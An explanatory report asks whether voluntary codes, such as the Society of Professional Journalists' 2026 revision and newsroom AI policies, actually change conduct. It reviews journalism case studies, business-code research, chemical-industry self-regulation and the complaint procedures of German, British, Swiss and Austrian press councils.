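# Do voluntary professional codes constrain how organizations use AI? The evidence from journalism

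## What is a voluntary code, and what would count as constraining anyone?

A voluntary code is a set of rules that a profession or an organization writes for itself and that no law requires it to follow. American journalists have had such codes for about a century, and many countries have bodies that hear complaints under journalism codes. Since 2023 hundreds of newsrooms have added written rules on artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a reporter may draft with a chatbot and what the paper must tell its readers. Organizations in many other fields are writing similar rules, mostly with no history to judge them by. Journalism's long experience with codes makes it a good place to find out whether such rules change what people do.

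Whether a rule exists, whether breaches are detected, and whether reporters change their habits are three separate questions. Publishing a code shows only that a rule exists, and a newsroom could in principle catch every breach without changing how any reporter works. People who praise or dismiss voluntary codes often confuse these questions, so it helps to separate them from the start.

### Codes, councils, ombudsmen and AI policies

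The most cited American ethics code belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an association with somewhere between 4,000 and 5,000 members. It fits on a poster, under four headings that tell journalists to find and report the truth, to limit the harm they do, to stay independent, and to answer openly for their work. The society borrowed its first code from the American Society of Newspaper Editors in 1926 and wrote its own in 1973, as SPJ recounts in *What is ethical journalism and why is it important?*

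Anyone may use SPJ's code. A position paper from SPJ's ethics committee calls the code entirely voluntary and names only one check on misconduct, which is that journalists should expose the unethical practices of other journalists. The society does not investigate complaints even against its own members, according to an SPJ statement quoted by iMediaEthics in *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists*. SPJ usually cites the First Amendment to explain this lack of enforcement. The amendment explains why no court or agency could enforce the code, but it limits government, not private associations, which can generally expel a member who plagiarizes. SPJ has chosen not to because it believes open criticism works better than "quasi-judicial proceedings".

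SPJ's code binds journalists only where an employer adopts it, which can make its rules a condition of employment. Many hundreds of newsrooms, often small ones, have adopted or adapted the code, a member of SPJ's revision committee wrote in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026). Employers have fired reporters for plagiarism and for accepting gifts. "An employer can do that; an association of volunteers cannot," SPJ's ethics committee wrote.

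In 2026 SPJ revised the code for the first time in 12 years. AI was the top reason, according to *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, Associated Press, 2026). The 967-word draft that the committee released in August did not use the term "AI" because the drafters feared it would date the text, according to *Revising the Ethics Code* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). The draft instead said that journalists are "ethically responsible for their work" whatever tools they use. It did not ban using AI to research, outline or write articles, although journalists' unions were pressing for limits.

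SPJ's board endorsed the revision on September 25, and members approved it in early October with 93% in favor, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). SPJ's announcement lists AI and machine-generated content among the subjects of the changes. The code remains voluntary, so the vote gave the society no new way to detect or respond to breaches.

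A press council is a body, usually set up and paid for by publishers and journalists, that uses a shared code to judge complaints. Sweden has had one since 1916. Councils cover the outlets that agree to take part, and in many countries some refuse. *Self-regulation and self-regulatory press and media councils*, from AIPCE, the alliance of European councils, describes the councils' judgments as moral statements and says they impose no sanctions or fines. This is a narrow use of "sanction". If the word means any consequence for a breach, from a printed correction to dismissal, then having to publish a ruling against oneself is a mild sanction. The German Press Council's most severe measure is a reprimand (*Rüge*), which most publishers have agreed to print.

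An ombudsman investigates readers' complaints, usually for a single news organization, which pays the ombudsman's salary. In Sweden and Ireland, the ombudsman works alongside the press council instead. Some papers use the title public editor or readers' editor. The Louisville Courier-Journal appointed the first ombudsman at an American newspaper in 1967, and more than forty US papers had one at the peak, before cost-cutting removed many of the posts. *The Role of a News Ombudsman* (Sunderland, 2020) recommends that the ombudsman report to the board or chief executive and never to the editor. Even then, the findings are advice, and management decides whether to act on them. Sunderland ran the international association of ombudsmen when he wrote this, so he had no reason to understate their powers.

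AI policies, the newest of the four, are an organization's own written rules on how its staff and contributors may use AI. Management writes the policy and can enforce it like any other workplace rule, which on paper gives it more force than anything SPJ or a press council can offer. But it constrains the staff and not the owner, who can rewrite it to get more AI copy. Eric Deggans, a member of SPJ's revision committee, told Noveck that owners of news outlets too often press their employees to do unethical things. Policies also differ a great deal between newsrooms. Another committee member, Jackie Padilla, said that this can confuse journalists and audiences, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026).

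### Why organizations write codes

Some of the reasons for adopting a code have little to do with controlling anyone. Publishers can use a code to show the public that journalists have standards, which is useful when trust is low, whether or not a given reporter has read it. *Get on TRACK* (Koene, 2025), a study of press councils in the European Union, found the same motive among publishers, who want readers to be able to tell journalism from everything else online.

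Fear of legislation is another. Five publishers and five journalists founded the German Press Council in November 1956 in response to a planned federal press law, according to the council's own chronicle, *Chronik des Deutschen Presserats*. In Denmark, publishers and journalists fell out, their voluntary council came to cover only part of the media, and the state replaced it with a statutory one. Sunderland describes a milder pressure in Australia, where the broadcasting regulator in practice leaves a complaint alone until the broadcaster's own complaints process has dealt with it, so a broadcaster with a decent internal process has less contact with the regulator.

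A code can also guide staff who want to do the right thing but are unsure what it is. When SPJ invited comments on its draft, it said the code is generally meant to make journalists notice that a decision has an ethical side, not to solve ethical problems.

These motives matter when judging results. A code written to reassure readers succeeds once they have seen it, and one written to head off a law succeeds if parliament loses interest. Either code can fully achieve its purpose without changing how reporters work.

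### What constraint means

A rule constrains someone when it makes them act differently than they would have without it. It is hard to establish how they would have acted without the rule.

Suppose a newspaper bans AI-generated photographs of news events and publishes none for two years. It has complied fully, but if its picture desk would never have used such images anyway, the ban changed nothing. SPJ's ethics committee writes that thousands of journalists follow its code, which may well be true, but it doesn't say how many of them would have behaved the same way without the code. Comparing newsrooms is even harder, because careful editors are probably more likely to write rules in the first place. If a newsroom with a policy behaves better than one without, the reason may be its editors' care rather than the policy.

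Observers can also wrongly conclude that a policy has no effect. A newsroom with a strict policy and a string of embarrassing breaches looks like a failure, but it might have had three times as many without the policy.

### One rule, step by step

A voluntary code might include the rule "label AI-written text". A reporter on a regional paper has a chatbot draft a story about a town council meeting, tidies it up and files it under her name with no label. Several things have to happen in turn for the rule to change what she does next time.

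1. She has to know about it. The rule may sit in a handbook that she last opened in her first week, and a freelancer may never have received the handbook at all. Deggans told Noveck he wished that more working journalists would review the SPJ code, and that one hangs on newsroom walls.
2. The rule has to cover her case. She rewrote perhaps a third of the draft. Is the result AI-written? What if the chatbot had supplied only the outline, or the headline? Broad wording of the kind SPJ's drafters chose ages well, but it makes this step harder. If every fact in her story is correct, it is not obvious that she has broken a rule that holds her responsible for her work.
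3. Someone has to notice. A missing label is invisible to readers, who see an ordinary news story. Editors may catch it if the chatbot invented a quotation, or if a colleague talks. Otherwise they can turn to an AI detector, software that estimates whether a text was written by AI, and it returns an estimate, which she can dispute.
4. Someone has to judge it. SPJ will not. Her editor can, and so can an ombudsman if the paper has one. A press council can if the paper takes part, the shared code covers labels and somebody complains.
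5. A consequence has to follow. It might be a label added to the story afterwards, a printed ruling, a talk with the editor or the loss of her job.
6. Her later conduct, or her colleagues', has to change. Labeling the next story would count, and so would giving up the chatbot. But she might also learn to rewrite her drafts more thoroughly so that nobody can tell. That is a change in conduct, and the rule caused it, but readers are no better informed.

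If, for illustration, each of the last four steps had an even chance of happening once she had broken the rule, only one breach in sixteen would lead to any change in behavior.

A code can also work without anyone detecting or judging a violation, when a reporter reads the rule, agrees that it applies and labels the story. If voluntary codes work at all, most of their effect may come this way, from people who were willing to comply and needed to be told what to do. This fails with people who have a reason not to comply, such as a deadline or a suspicion that a label will put readers off. For them the chance of discovery matters, and with unlabeled AI text it may be low.

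### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the natural way to learn whether staff know a rule exists and what they think of it, but they are poor evidence of conduct because people tend to under-report behavior they believe is wrong. SPJ surveyed 361 journalists and 367 news consumers for its revision, and at least 80% of respondents said they would consider it unethical for journalists not to disclose their use of AI, according to Trusting News' *Listen to what the public says about journalism ethics*. The samples were not nationally representative, and people who fill in a questionnaire on journalism ethics probably care about it more than most. Even a perfect sample would have measured approval of disclosure, not whether newsrooms disclose their use of AI.

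Experiments are the best way to test cause. A researcher gives a written rule to a random half of the participants and compares the two halves, so careful people should be spread across both. However, participants usually spend only a few minutes on an invented dilemma, with no deadline and no editor, and they may guess what the researcher hopes to see. Such an experiment can test whether reading a rule changes a decision, but it reveals little about whether a reprimand changes a newsroom six months later.

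Audits of published work examine what newsrooms actually do. A researcher collects articles and checks how many contain AI text and how many carry a label. The results depend heavily on the detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 articles, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 180 articles correctly and 98 incorrectly, so more than a third of the flagged articles are human-written. An audit can still give a decent estimate for a whole industry, because a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them, but it is much weaker evidence against one reporter. Unless the audit compares newsrooms with and without a rule, or the same newsroom before and after adopting one, it can show whether newsrooms comply with the rule but not whether the rule constrains them.

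Complaint statistics look like hard numbers, and they are the easiest to misread. Koene gathered the views of 144 experts and stakeholders in 18 European countries, and almost all named the public's ignorance of press councils as one of the biggest problems. People do not complain to a body they have never heard of. The rules on who may complain also differ. More than half of the councils she studied accept complaints from anyone, while the others generally require a personal or direct interest, though some also admit organizations that represent an affected group. That matters a good deal for the labeling rule. An unlabeled but accurate story about a town council wrongs its readers in general and perhaps nobody in particular, so under the stricter systems there may be no one entitled to object. A low count can mean good conduct, an unknown council or a closed door, and a rising count may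 only mean that the council ran an advertising campaign. (Koene is secretary of the Dutch council and describes her report as practical, not scientific. On the weaknesses of councils, which she has no motive to exaggerate, that is less of a worry than on their benefits.)

Finally, individual incidents show, step by step, who noticed a violation, who judged it, and what happened to the reporter. A single firing proves that an employer can enforce a rule and sometimes does. But the public mostly hears about violations that someone caught, and these tend to involve glaring errors such as invented sources or quotations. A competent, accurate article with unlabeled AI use goes unnoticed, so counting incidents cannot show how often people break the rule or how often it stops them.

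## Do people who have a written code act differently from people who do not?

Researchers have tested the effect of codes more often on managers, software developers and chemical companies than on journalists, and their results conflict. Reading a code seems to have little effect on people's decisions. Codes look more useful in workplaces where managers back them and staff argue about them, but good managers might get the same conduct without a code, so how much the code adds is unclear.

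### Journalists under different codes

In 1989 Pritchard and Morgan published a comparison of two newspapers with ethics codes, the *Indianapolis News* and the *Indianapolis Star*. Staff at the *News* had helped adopt their code, which put more weight on conflicts of interest, such as accepting gifts from sources. Managers at the *Star* had imposed a code that put more weight on reporting. The comparison is a natural experiment because the researchers had not arranged these differences. Pritchard and Morgan asked journalists at both papers what they would do in six hypothetical situations, three about conflicts of interest and three about reporting.

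*Developing Organizational Ethics Codes in Media Outlets* (Medvedeva, 2010) reports that the *News* and *Star* journalists gave similar answers. If the content of a code guided decisions, the *News* journalists should have stood out on conflicts of interest and the *Star* journalists on reporting. Pritchard and Morgan concluded that any link between a code's content and journalists' behavior is "almost certainly indirect" and works through other things, such as a newsroom's unwritten rules.

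This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison included no newspaper without a code, so it tested only whether the differences between the two codes mattered. If both codes had made journalists equally more careful, the answers would also have matched.

Boeyink (1994), in *How Effective Are Codes of Ethics*, examined the part that codes had played in real cases, rather than hypothetical ones, in three newsrooms. Codes are likely to matter, he wrote, where a newsroom's leaders are committed to its standards and encourage discussion of controversial cases, and where the staff are alert to ethical questions. The journalists valued codes mainly for consistency. Without one, an editor might allow an unnamed source in one story and refuse it in a similar story a week later.

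Case studies like this can show that people brought up the code in an argument, but not what they would have decided without it. Few researchers have tried to find that out for journalism. Medvedeva found only a handful of studies of codes in single newsrooms. Fox, Saunders and colleagues (2023) were still asking, in *What is the purpose of a code of ethics for the press?*, whether press codes affect how journalists behave.

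### Showing people a code before they decide

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a more direct test, with software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". To test whether it does, the researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told a random half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then picked one of two actions, or "unsure", in 11 scenarios, most of them based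 on questions that programmers had posted on an online forum.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive and work from home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% would have stayed late, whether or not they had seen the code. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to build test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

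The researchers tracked the students' visits to the page with the full text of the code, and the result was the same without the two students who had barely looked at it. The researchers did not track the professionals' visits.

There are better reasons for caution. Each group had only about fifty people. If a scenario split the control group evenly and the code changed the answers of ten people in every hundred, an experiment of this size would miss the change more than four times in five. The control group had also just been told that its employer cared about ethics, so McNamara and colleagues were comparing a code with a general reminder about ethics rather than with no reminder. And they measured what people said they would do, because the software engineering researchers they interviewed in a pilot had been reluctant to discuss dilemmas they had faced.

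News of the Volkswagen scandal seemed to influence students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who recognized the story behind the scenario would have built the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious examples might influence developers where a code does not. But the study did not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow that kind of news may be more careful anyway.

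Later writers have sometimes overstated the experiment's findings. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), its main finding was that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change the behavior of tech professionals. McNamara and colleagues claimed only that they had found no evidence of an effect, and added that more participants might have revealed one. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also relies on this one modest experiment to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

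Several older experiments found fewer unethical choices where people had a code or something like it. Kaptein and Schwartz's *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008) describes one by Hegarty and Sims, in which 165 business students made a series of decisions about paying a kickback. Students who first received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behavior made more ethical decisions than students whose letter did not mention ethics.

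Ford and colleagues used a harder test in 1982 and found almost no effect. Respondents considered a case in which a boss's error makes a break-even project look highly profitable, and the boss asks an employee to sign his version and destroy the real figures. Some respondents learned that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior, and the others learned that the code did not cover the case. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reasonably object that the experiment shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. Even on that reading, a code may not help a reporter much when an editor wants more AI copy.

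### Why studies of business codes disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 empirical studies of codes that companies write for themselves. In 35% of them the researchers found that codes work, in 16% they found a weak effect, in 33% no significant effect and in 14% mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. (Kaptein was also a director at KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies to develop codes. A consultant with that sideline had every reason to report a better score.)

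Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measured success. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions, and questionnaires tend to give more favorable results than other methods. When the Ethics Resource Center, an American organization, asked managers in 1980 about their own company's code, 91% were satisfied with it. Another researcher asked one person at each of 650 companies whether the code helped to ensure sound conduct, and the answers were positive. Only four of the 79 studies used anything like objective data. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against them between 1973 and 1980. She found a slight effect that was not statistically significant.

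Kaptein and Wempe took measurements at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands before and after it introduced a new code. Six months later, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. This is about the most concrete benefit in the review, and newsroom researchers could use a similar measure, such as the number of corrections. But the result comes from one organization with nothing to compare it to, and Kaptein and Schwartz warn that measuring soon after a launch can make a code look too effective, because enthusiasm fades.

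#### Who chooses to have a code

Even objective data can mislead if the organizations that adopt codes differ from those that don't. When careful editors are the ones who write codes, the codes look more effective than they are. But a company in legal trouble also has a strong reason to write a code, so companies with codes may have worse records for reasons unrelated to the code.

Economists call a version of this problem adverse selection. Firms with the most to hide are the most eager to join a program that makes them look responsible, because they gain the most from it. Economists have studied this closely in Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 in response to the public's low opinion of the industry. Members commit to codes on pollution prevention and safety. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental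 codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

Many chemical companies did not join the program, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox made that comparison in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Members had reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the sample covered 1,500 companies and that the analysis accounted for plant size and type of product. At that time the program had no mechanism for enforcing its codes.

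Adverse selection is one possible explanation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses two more. Under moral hazard, a company relaxes once it has joined because the group's reputation protects it. Under free riding, companies leave the effort to others because the whole industry benefits when the public trusts it more. If dirtier companies were simply more likely to join, the program may have done no harm, while moral hazard would mean that joining made them worse.

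Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables. This method needs a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its pollution. Researchers then use only the differences in membership that this factor explains, which should remove the effect of a firm's own character. Even after this correction, the result was unfavorable to Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place the study among those that found voluntary programs counterproductive, but note that other economists argue just as firmly that such programs reduce pollution.

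*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that participation did improve safety. The outside push in this study was regulatory pressure over pollution, which makes a firm more likely to join and is argued to have no direct effect on accidents. That assumption is the weak point, because a firm that regulators are watching may become more careful about everything. Some of the improvement attributed to the program would then be due to the regulators.

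If both results hold, the same voluntary program made plants safer but not cleaner. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Similarly, an invented quotation embarrasses the newspaper that prints it, while an accurate story with no AI label costs the newspaper nothing and may save it money. The chemical industry's record therefore suggests that voluntary rules are more likely to prevent invented quotations than missing labels, though this is evidence from only one industry.

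#### What comes with the code

Organizations seldom introduce a code on its own. They add training, an ethics office, a procedure for complaints or a threat of dismissal, so a study that records only whether a code exists will include the effects of these measures in its estimate of the code's effect. In 1994 the Ethics Resource Center found that a code without such support had a negative effect on how employees saw ethical behavior at their workplace, but a code combined with training and an ethics office had a positive one. Laczniak and Inderrieden's exercise with students suggested that codes have an effect only if sanctions come with them.

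Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, tried to separate the effect of having a code from the effects of its content, how often and how well the organization communicated it, and how far senior and local managers had made it part of the work. Together, these factors explained 32% of the unethical behavior recorded in the study. The existence of a code explained very little by itself, and under some conditions a code made things worse.

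Research on workplace AI policies has the same problem. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed people who use ChatGPT at work and compared 103 whose employers had a policy with 121 whose employers had none. Its definition of a policy included restricting ChatGPT to certain departments, requiring training before use, limiting which documents staff may enter, and requiring them to anonymize data. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from compulsory training or from some staff having no access to ChatGPT. This may not matter to an employer, which can adopt the whole package, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a written rule achieves on its own, and many small newsrooms can offer little more than a written rule.

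The field has been slow to produce better studies. Kaptein and Schwartz knew of only three studies that had followed an organization over time. According to *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis on business codes, many of the primary studies are poor and few researchers have pooled them in a meta-analysis.

### Do codes work through discussion?

Defenders of codes can accept most of this. They reply that a code works through use rather than by being read: when colleagues argue over what it should contain, when an editor appeals to it in a dispute, and when a junior reporter can point to it as a reason to refuse. Kaptein and Wempe summarize this as "A code is nothing, coding is everything". *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) similarly favors ethical deliberation over codes of conduct in software development.

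Journalists do not read their codes much. A National Press Club study found that 69% of mainstream news organizations had a code but only 21% consulted it regularly, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Most newsrooms have ethics codes, but don't use them* (2011). For *But Will Reporters Use Them?*, Shepard (1994) talked to a handful of American reporters, who relied on instinct and consulted dictionaries far more often than ethics codes. Some did not know whether their paper had a code.

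In Australia, Carolyn Varley interviewed 30 staff of the Herald and Weekly Times newspaper group a year after it introduced a code. Twenty-four said they had read it, but only three had used it, and 22 could not discuss any specific clause, according to the news site Crikey. The code's clauses are therefore unlikely to have had much effect on the group's journalism.

Boeyink's work is the best support that defenders of codes have. After his three-newsroom study, he examined controversial cases at the Louisville Courier-Journal in *Codes and culture at The Courier-Journal* (1998). He concluded that the newspaper's code was effective, especially on conflicts of interest, and that a critical factor was a culture in which editors vigorously backed the standards and encouraged debate over hard cases. He also found that the newsroom's hierarchy, its finances and the editors' personal beliefs affected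 decisions.

This supports the defenders' account without settling it. Boeyink chose the Courier-Journal because it was known for its commitment to ethics, so its editors might have made the same decisions without a code. He did not compare it with a newsroom that had the same culture but no code. The account is also difficult to disprove, because its defenders can blame the culture whenever a code fails.

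The Indianapolis study comes closest to a proper test of whether taking part matters, because the *News* had involved its staff in adopting the code and the *Star* had not. If it does matter, the *News* journalists should have judged differently, above all on conflicts of interest, which their code emphasized, but they did not. This should slightly lower confidence in the slogan. Helping to adopt a code once is different from arguing about cases every week, and answers to hypothetical questions might not show what people learn from such arguments. Kaptein and Schwartz found no study of business codes that linked a code's effect to the way the company had developed it.

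Boeyink's result on conflicts of interest is easier to believe than the rest, because rules about them tend to be concrete. A reporter knows whether she has accepted a gift or taken a second job with a company she covers, and an editor who finds out can tell that she broke the rule. A ban on AI-generated news photographs is also concrete, but a rule to use AI responsibly is vague and may mean nothing in a newsroom where nobody discusses how to apply it to particular cases.

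Management can also back a code without anyone discussing it. Gannett, the owner of the *Cincinnati Enquirer*, required every employee to read and sign its corporate code every year, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2002). That did not prevent an *Enquirer* reporter from breaking into the voicemail of the banana company Chiquita. Gannett responded in 1999 with eight pages of newsroom principles, compared with two pages in the corporate code. But the journalists in scandals like this one already knew they were crossing a line, so a longer text was an odd remedy.

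The philosopher John Ladd, whom Kaptein and Schwartz quote, turned this point into a general objection to codes. He argued that people who most need a code will ignore it, and good people already know what to do. This leaves out people who mean well but are unsure. Probably few reporters are unsure about plagiarism, since they learn early that it is wrong. AI is different because the tools are recent, and colleagues at the same paper can disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot may write a first draft. Medvedeva cites interviews by Wilkins and Coleman in which journalists thought codes were useful to young reporters but less useful to veterans. Veterans are also new to AI, so a written rule might change more of their decisions than the older studies suggest.

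## What happens when someone complains to a press council?

Editors can ignore their own newsroom's code without anyone outside noticing. A press council limits that freedom because people from other organizations decide whether the paper broke the rules. But councils depend heavily on readers to bring them cases, most complaints fail early, and the heaviest penalty councils regularly impose is making the paper publish the criticism.

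### One complaint in Germany

In August 2025 the Israeli army killed Anas al-Sharif, an Al Jazeera reporter, in Gaza. The Berlin daily taz reported that BILD.DE, the website of Germany's largest tabloid, called him a Hamas terrorist without enough objective evidence. The German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat) received complaints from 328 people about the article, according to the council's *Presserat entscheidet über Massenbeschwerde*.

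The council had not searched for the article. It takes up cases when readers complain and does not monitor the press (Grimberg 2026, *70 Jahre Selbstkontrolle*, an interview with the council's managing director, Roman Portack). Most complainants in 2024 were private individuals, and 70% of complaints concerned online articles, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2024*, the council's annual report.

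The council first checks that a complaint is one it can deal with. According to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *70 Jahre Presserat* (2026), it covers the print media and those websites that have signed up to it, but not radio or television. In 2024 it turned away 625 complaints on formal grounds. Some people complained that a paper had not printed their letter or had deleted their comment. Others had missed the deadline, were complaining about a broadcaster or did not say which article they meant. The council did not examine eighteen free advertising papers because they had never signed the commitment.

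The council then screens the remaining complaints for substance. It rejected another 507 at this stage because it saw no sign of a breach. Many people complain, for instance, about opinion pieces they disagree with, and the council does not rule on whether an opinion is right.

What remains goes to one of three committees, in which publishers and journalists' unions have equal numbers of seats and nobody is paid. A fourth committee handles data protection. The newsroom can respond to the complaint. In the al-Sharif case, the committee unanimously found that BILD.DE had grossly neglected its duty of care and seriously damaged the reporter's honor. It cleared two other outlets that 15 people had complained about. One had run a headline that attributed to the army the claim that al-Sharif drew a salary from Hamas, and the other had asked whether he was a journalist or a terrorist. Both had reported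 the accusation without adopting it. An editor who does this can still leave many readers with much the same impression as if the outlet had stated the accusation as fact.

If the committee finds a breach, it chooses from a scale of three sanctions:

- A notice (*Hinweis*) is the mildest. Fifteen Berlin universities and academics complained about a BILD article that accused signatories of an open letter of supporting "Jew-hatred demos". The council judged the attack exaggerated but permissible as opinion, and gave BILD a notice for a mistake in a picture caption.
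- A disapproval (*Missbilligung*) is more serious. One went to a regional paper for an article about "migrants from Morocco" living illegally in an attic, which the council thought likely to encourage generalizations about a whole group.
- A reprimand (*Rüge*) is the most severe. BILD.DE received one for a headline claiming that thousands of demonstrators had called for Israel to be bombed. The call had come from a few dozen people, while the main crowd was chanting that Israel was doing the bombing and Germany was paying for it.

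In the first of these cases, the complaint counts as a success in the statistics because the committee sanctioned the paper, but the complainants lost on everything they cared about.

BILD.DE received a reprimand over al-Sharif. Most publishers have promised to print their reprimands, but that promise was hard to get. In the early 1980s the journalists' side stopped cooperating because nobody had settled whether papers had to print reprimands, and the council did no work from 1982 to 1985. By late January 2025, outlets had published 73 of the 86 reprimands for 2024, or 85%, about the same share as the year before. The council lists every reprimand on its website and records whether the outlet has published it. Portack told Grimberg that BILD now prints nearly all of its reprimands and that the outlets that lag behind are mostly small and have little experience of the council.

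### Why 86 out of 2,215 is not a success rate

In 2024 the council received 2,215 complaints and issued 86 reprimands. These figures don't mean that 4% of complaints succeed, because the first roughly counts people and the second counts articles. When several people complain about the same article, the council bundles their complaints into one case. In 2024 it had 50 such bundles, covering complaints from 184 people. In the al-Sharif case, the extreme example, the council agreed with all 328 people who complained, but dividing reprimands by complaints would count one success and 327 failures.

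The committees dealt with 559 cases that year. They issued 133 notices, 98 disapprovals and the 86 reprimands, so 317 cases (57%) led to a sanction. In another 17 they found a breach but took no action because the newsroom had already corrected a minor error. They judged 194 complaints unfounded, and the remaining 31 were objections to earlier decisions and other special cases.

These numbers do not show what happened to all of one year's complaints. The 625 complaints that failed on formal grounds, the 507 that failed at screening and the 559 committee cases add up to 1,691, which is 524 fewer than the council received. Bundling explains 134 of the missing complaints. Most of the other 390 were presumably still in progress, because the council had not finished screening when it wrote the report. For example, complaints about coverage of the December 2024 attack on a Christmas market in Magdeburg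 had to wait for a meeting in March 2025.

More than half of the complaints that reached a committee succeeded in some form, and about 15% led to a reprimand. The success rate among everyone who complained was much lower, but many of them had grievances unrelated to the code.

### What the codes ask for

The council judges all these cases against the German Press Code, which it wrote in 1973 after working without a code for its first 17 years. The code has 16 sections, with more detailed guidelines under them. In 2024 the section on care in reporting accounted for 38 of the 86 reprimands, and the section on protecting personal privacy for 27. Some sections are quite precise. For instance, newspapers should not normally mention a suspect's origin unless there is a justified public interest in it. Under the last section, papers should publish their reprimands.

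The council discussed AI at length in 2024 and decided that newsrooms need not label texts produced with it. Its spokesman argued that a breach of the code is a breach whichever tool the journalist used. The council also added a passage to the preamble that makes everyone who signs the code responsible for all editorial content, however they produced it. A complaint that an accurate story drafted by a chatbot had no label would therefore probably fail at screening. Newsrooms must, however, mark AI-generated pictures as symbolic so that nobody takes them for photographs. AI texts can also still breach the code. In March 2026 the council reprimanded BUSINESS-INSIDER.DE for a first-person "experience report" by an author who did not exist, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026).

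Britain's equivalent is the Editors' Code of Practice, which also has 16 clauses. A committee made up mostly of editors writes it, and the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) applies it to most of the country's newspapers. Several clauses, including the one on privacy, allow exceptions in the public interest. According to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*, Clause 1, on accuracy, covered two "actively misleading" Birmingham Live headlines, including one claiming that Labour was scrapping free bus passes.

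Anyone may complain to IPSO about a significant inaccuracy, but it generally expects complaints under clauses such as privacy to come from the person affected. The discrimination clause protects individuals, so a reader who thinks an article insults an entire religion usually has no case under it. The wording of a code therefore determines both what counts as a breach and how many complaints fail before anyone looks at the article closely.

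### How other councils work

Joining any of the councils in the table below is voluntary. When IPSO began in 2014, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* chose to handle complaints themselves instead. The table uses the latest annual figures, but the last column can't be used to rank the councils because each one counts differently.

| Council | Who backs it | What starts a case | Strongest sanction | Latest yearly totals |
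|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Press Council | Publishers' associations and journalists' unions | A complaint | Reprimand, which most publishers have agreed to print | 2024: 2,215 complaints, 559 committee cases, 317 sanctions. 2025: more than 100 reprimands |
| IPSO (UK) | Publishers | A complaint; IPSO can also open a standards investigation but never has | Fine, never used | 2025: 6,284 complaints rejected or assessed, 53 upheld |
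| Swiss Press Council | A foundation of publishers', editors' and journalists' groups | A complaint, with a fee for everyone since 2026 | Critical ruling, which the outlet should summarize for its readers | 2025: 178 complaints received, 20 upheld wholly or partly |
| Austrian Press Council | Six associations of publishers, editors and journalists | A complaint from someone affected, or a notice from any reader | Finding of an ethics breach | 2025: 503 cases handled |

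Funding is the most obvious threat to a council's independence. British publishers pay for IPSO and agreed a new settlement with it in 2024, according to IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*. The German and Austrian councils receive a state subsidy as well as industry money. The subsidy makes them less dependent on the publishers they judge but, in principle, gives governments some leverage.

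Press councils in Ireland, Australia and Canada largely follow the same model, in which publishers fund the council and print its rulings. In Ireland a Press Ombudsman decides most cases first, and either side can appeal to the Press Council. None of these councils can fine a newspaper, and their main sanction is the publication of a critical ruling. Britain's second regulator, Impress, has relied mostly on charitable money. It has stronger formal powers, including fines, but most big publishers have never joined, so those powers apply mainly to small and local outlets.

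#### Austria: judging papers that have not agreed to it

The Austrian council has two procedures. Someone directly affected by an article can bring a complaint, and the council then acts as an arbitration tribunal under the code of civil procedure. Both the complainant and the publisher must accept its jurisdiction. Any other reader can send in a notice, and the council may give its opinion on the article whether or not the publisher takes part, according to Österreichischer Presserat's *Tätigkeitsbericht des Österreichischen Presserats für das Jahr 2025*.

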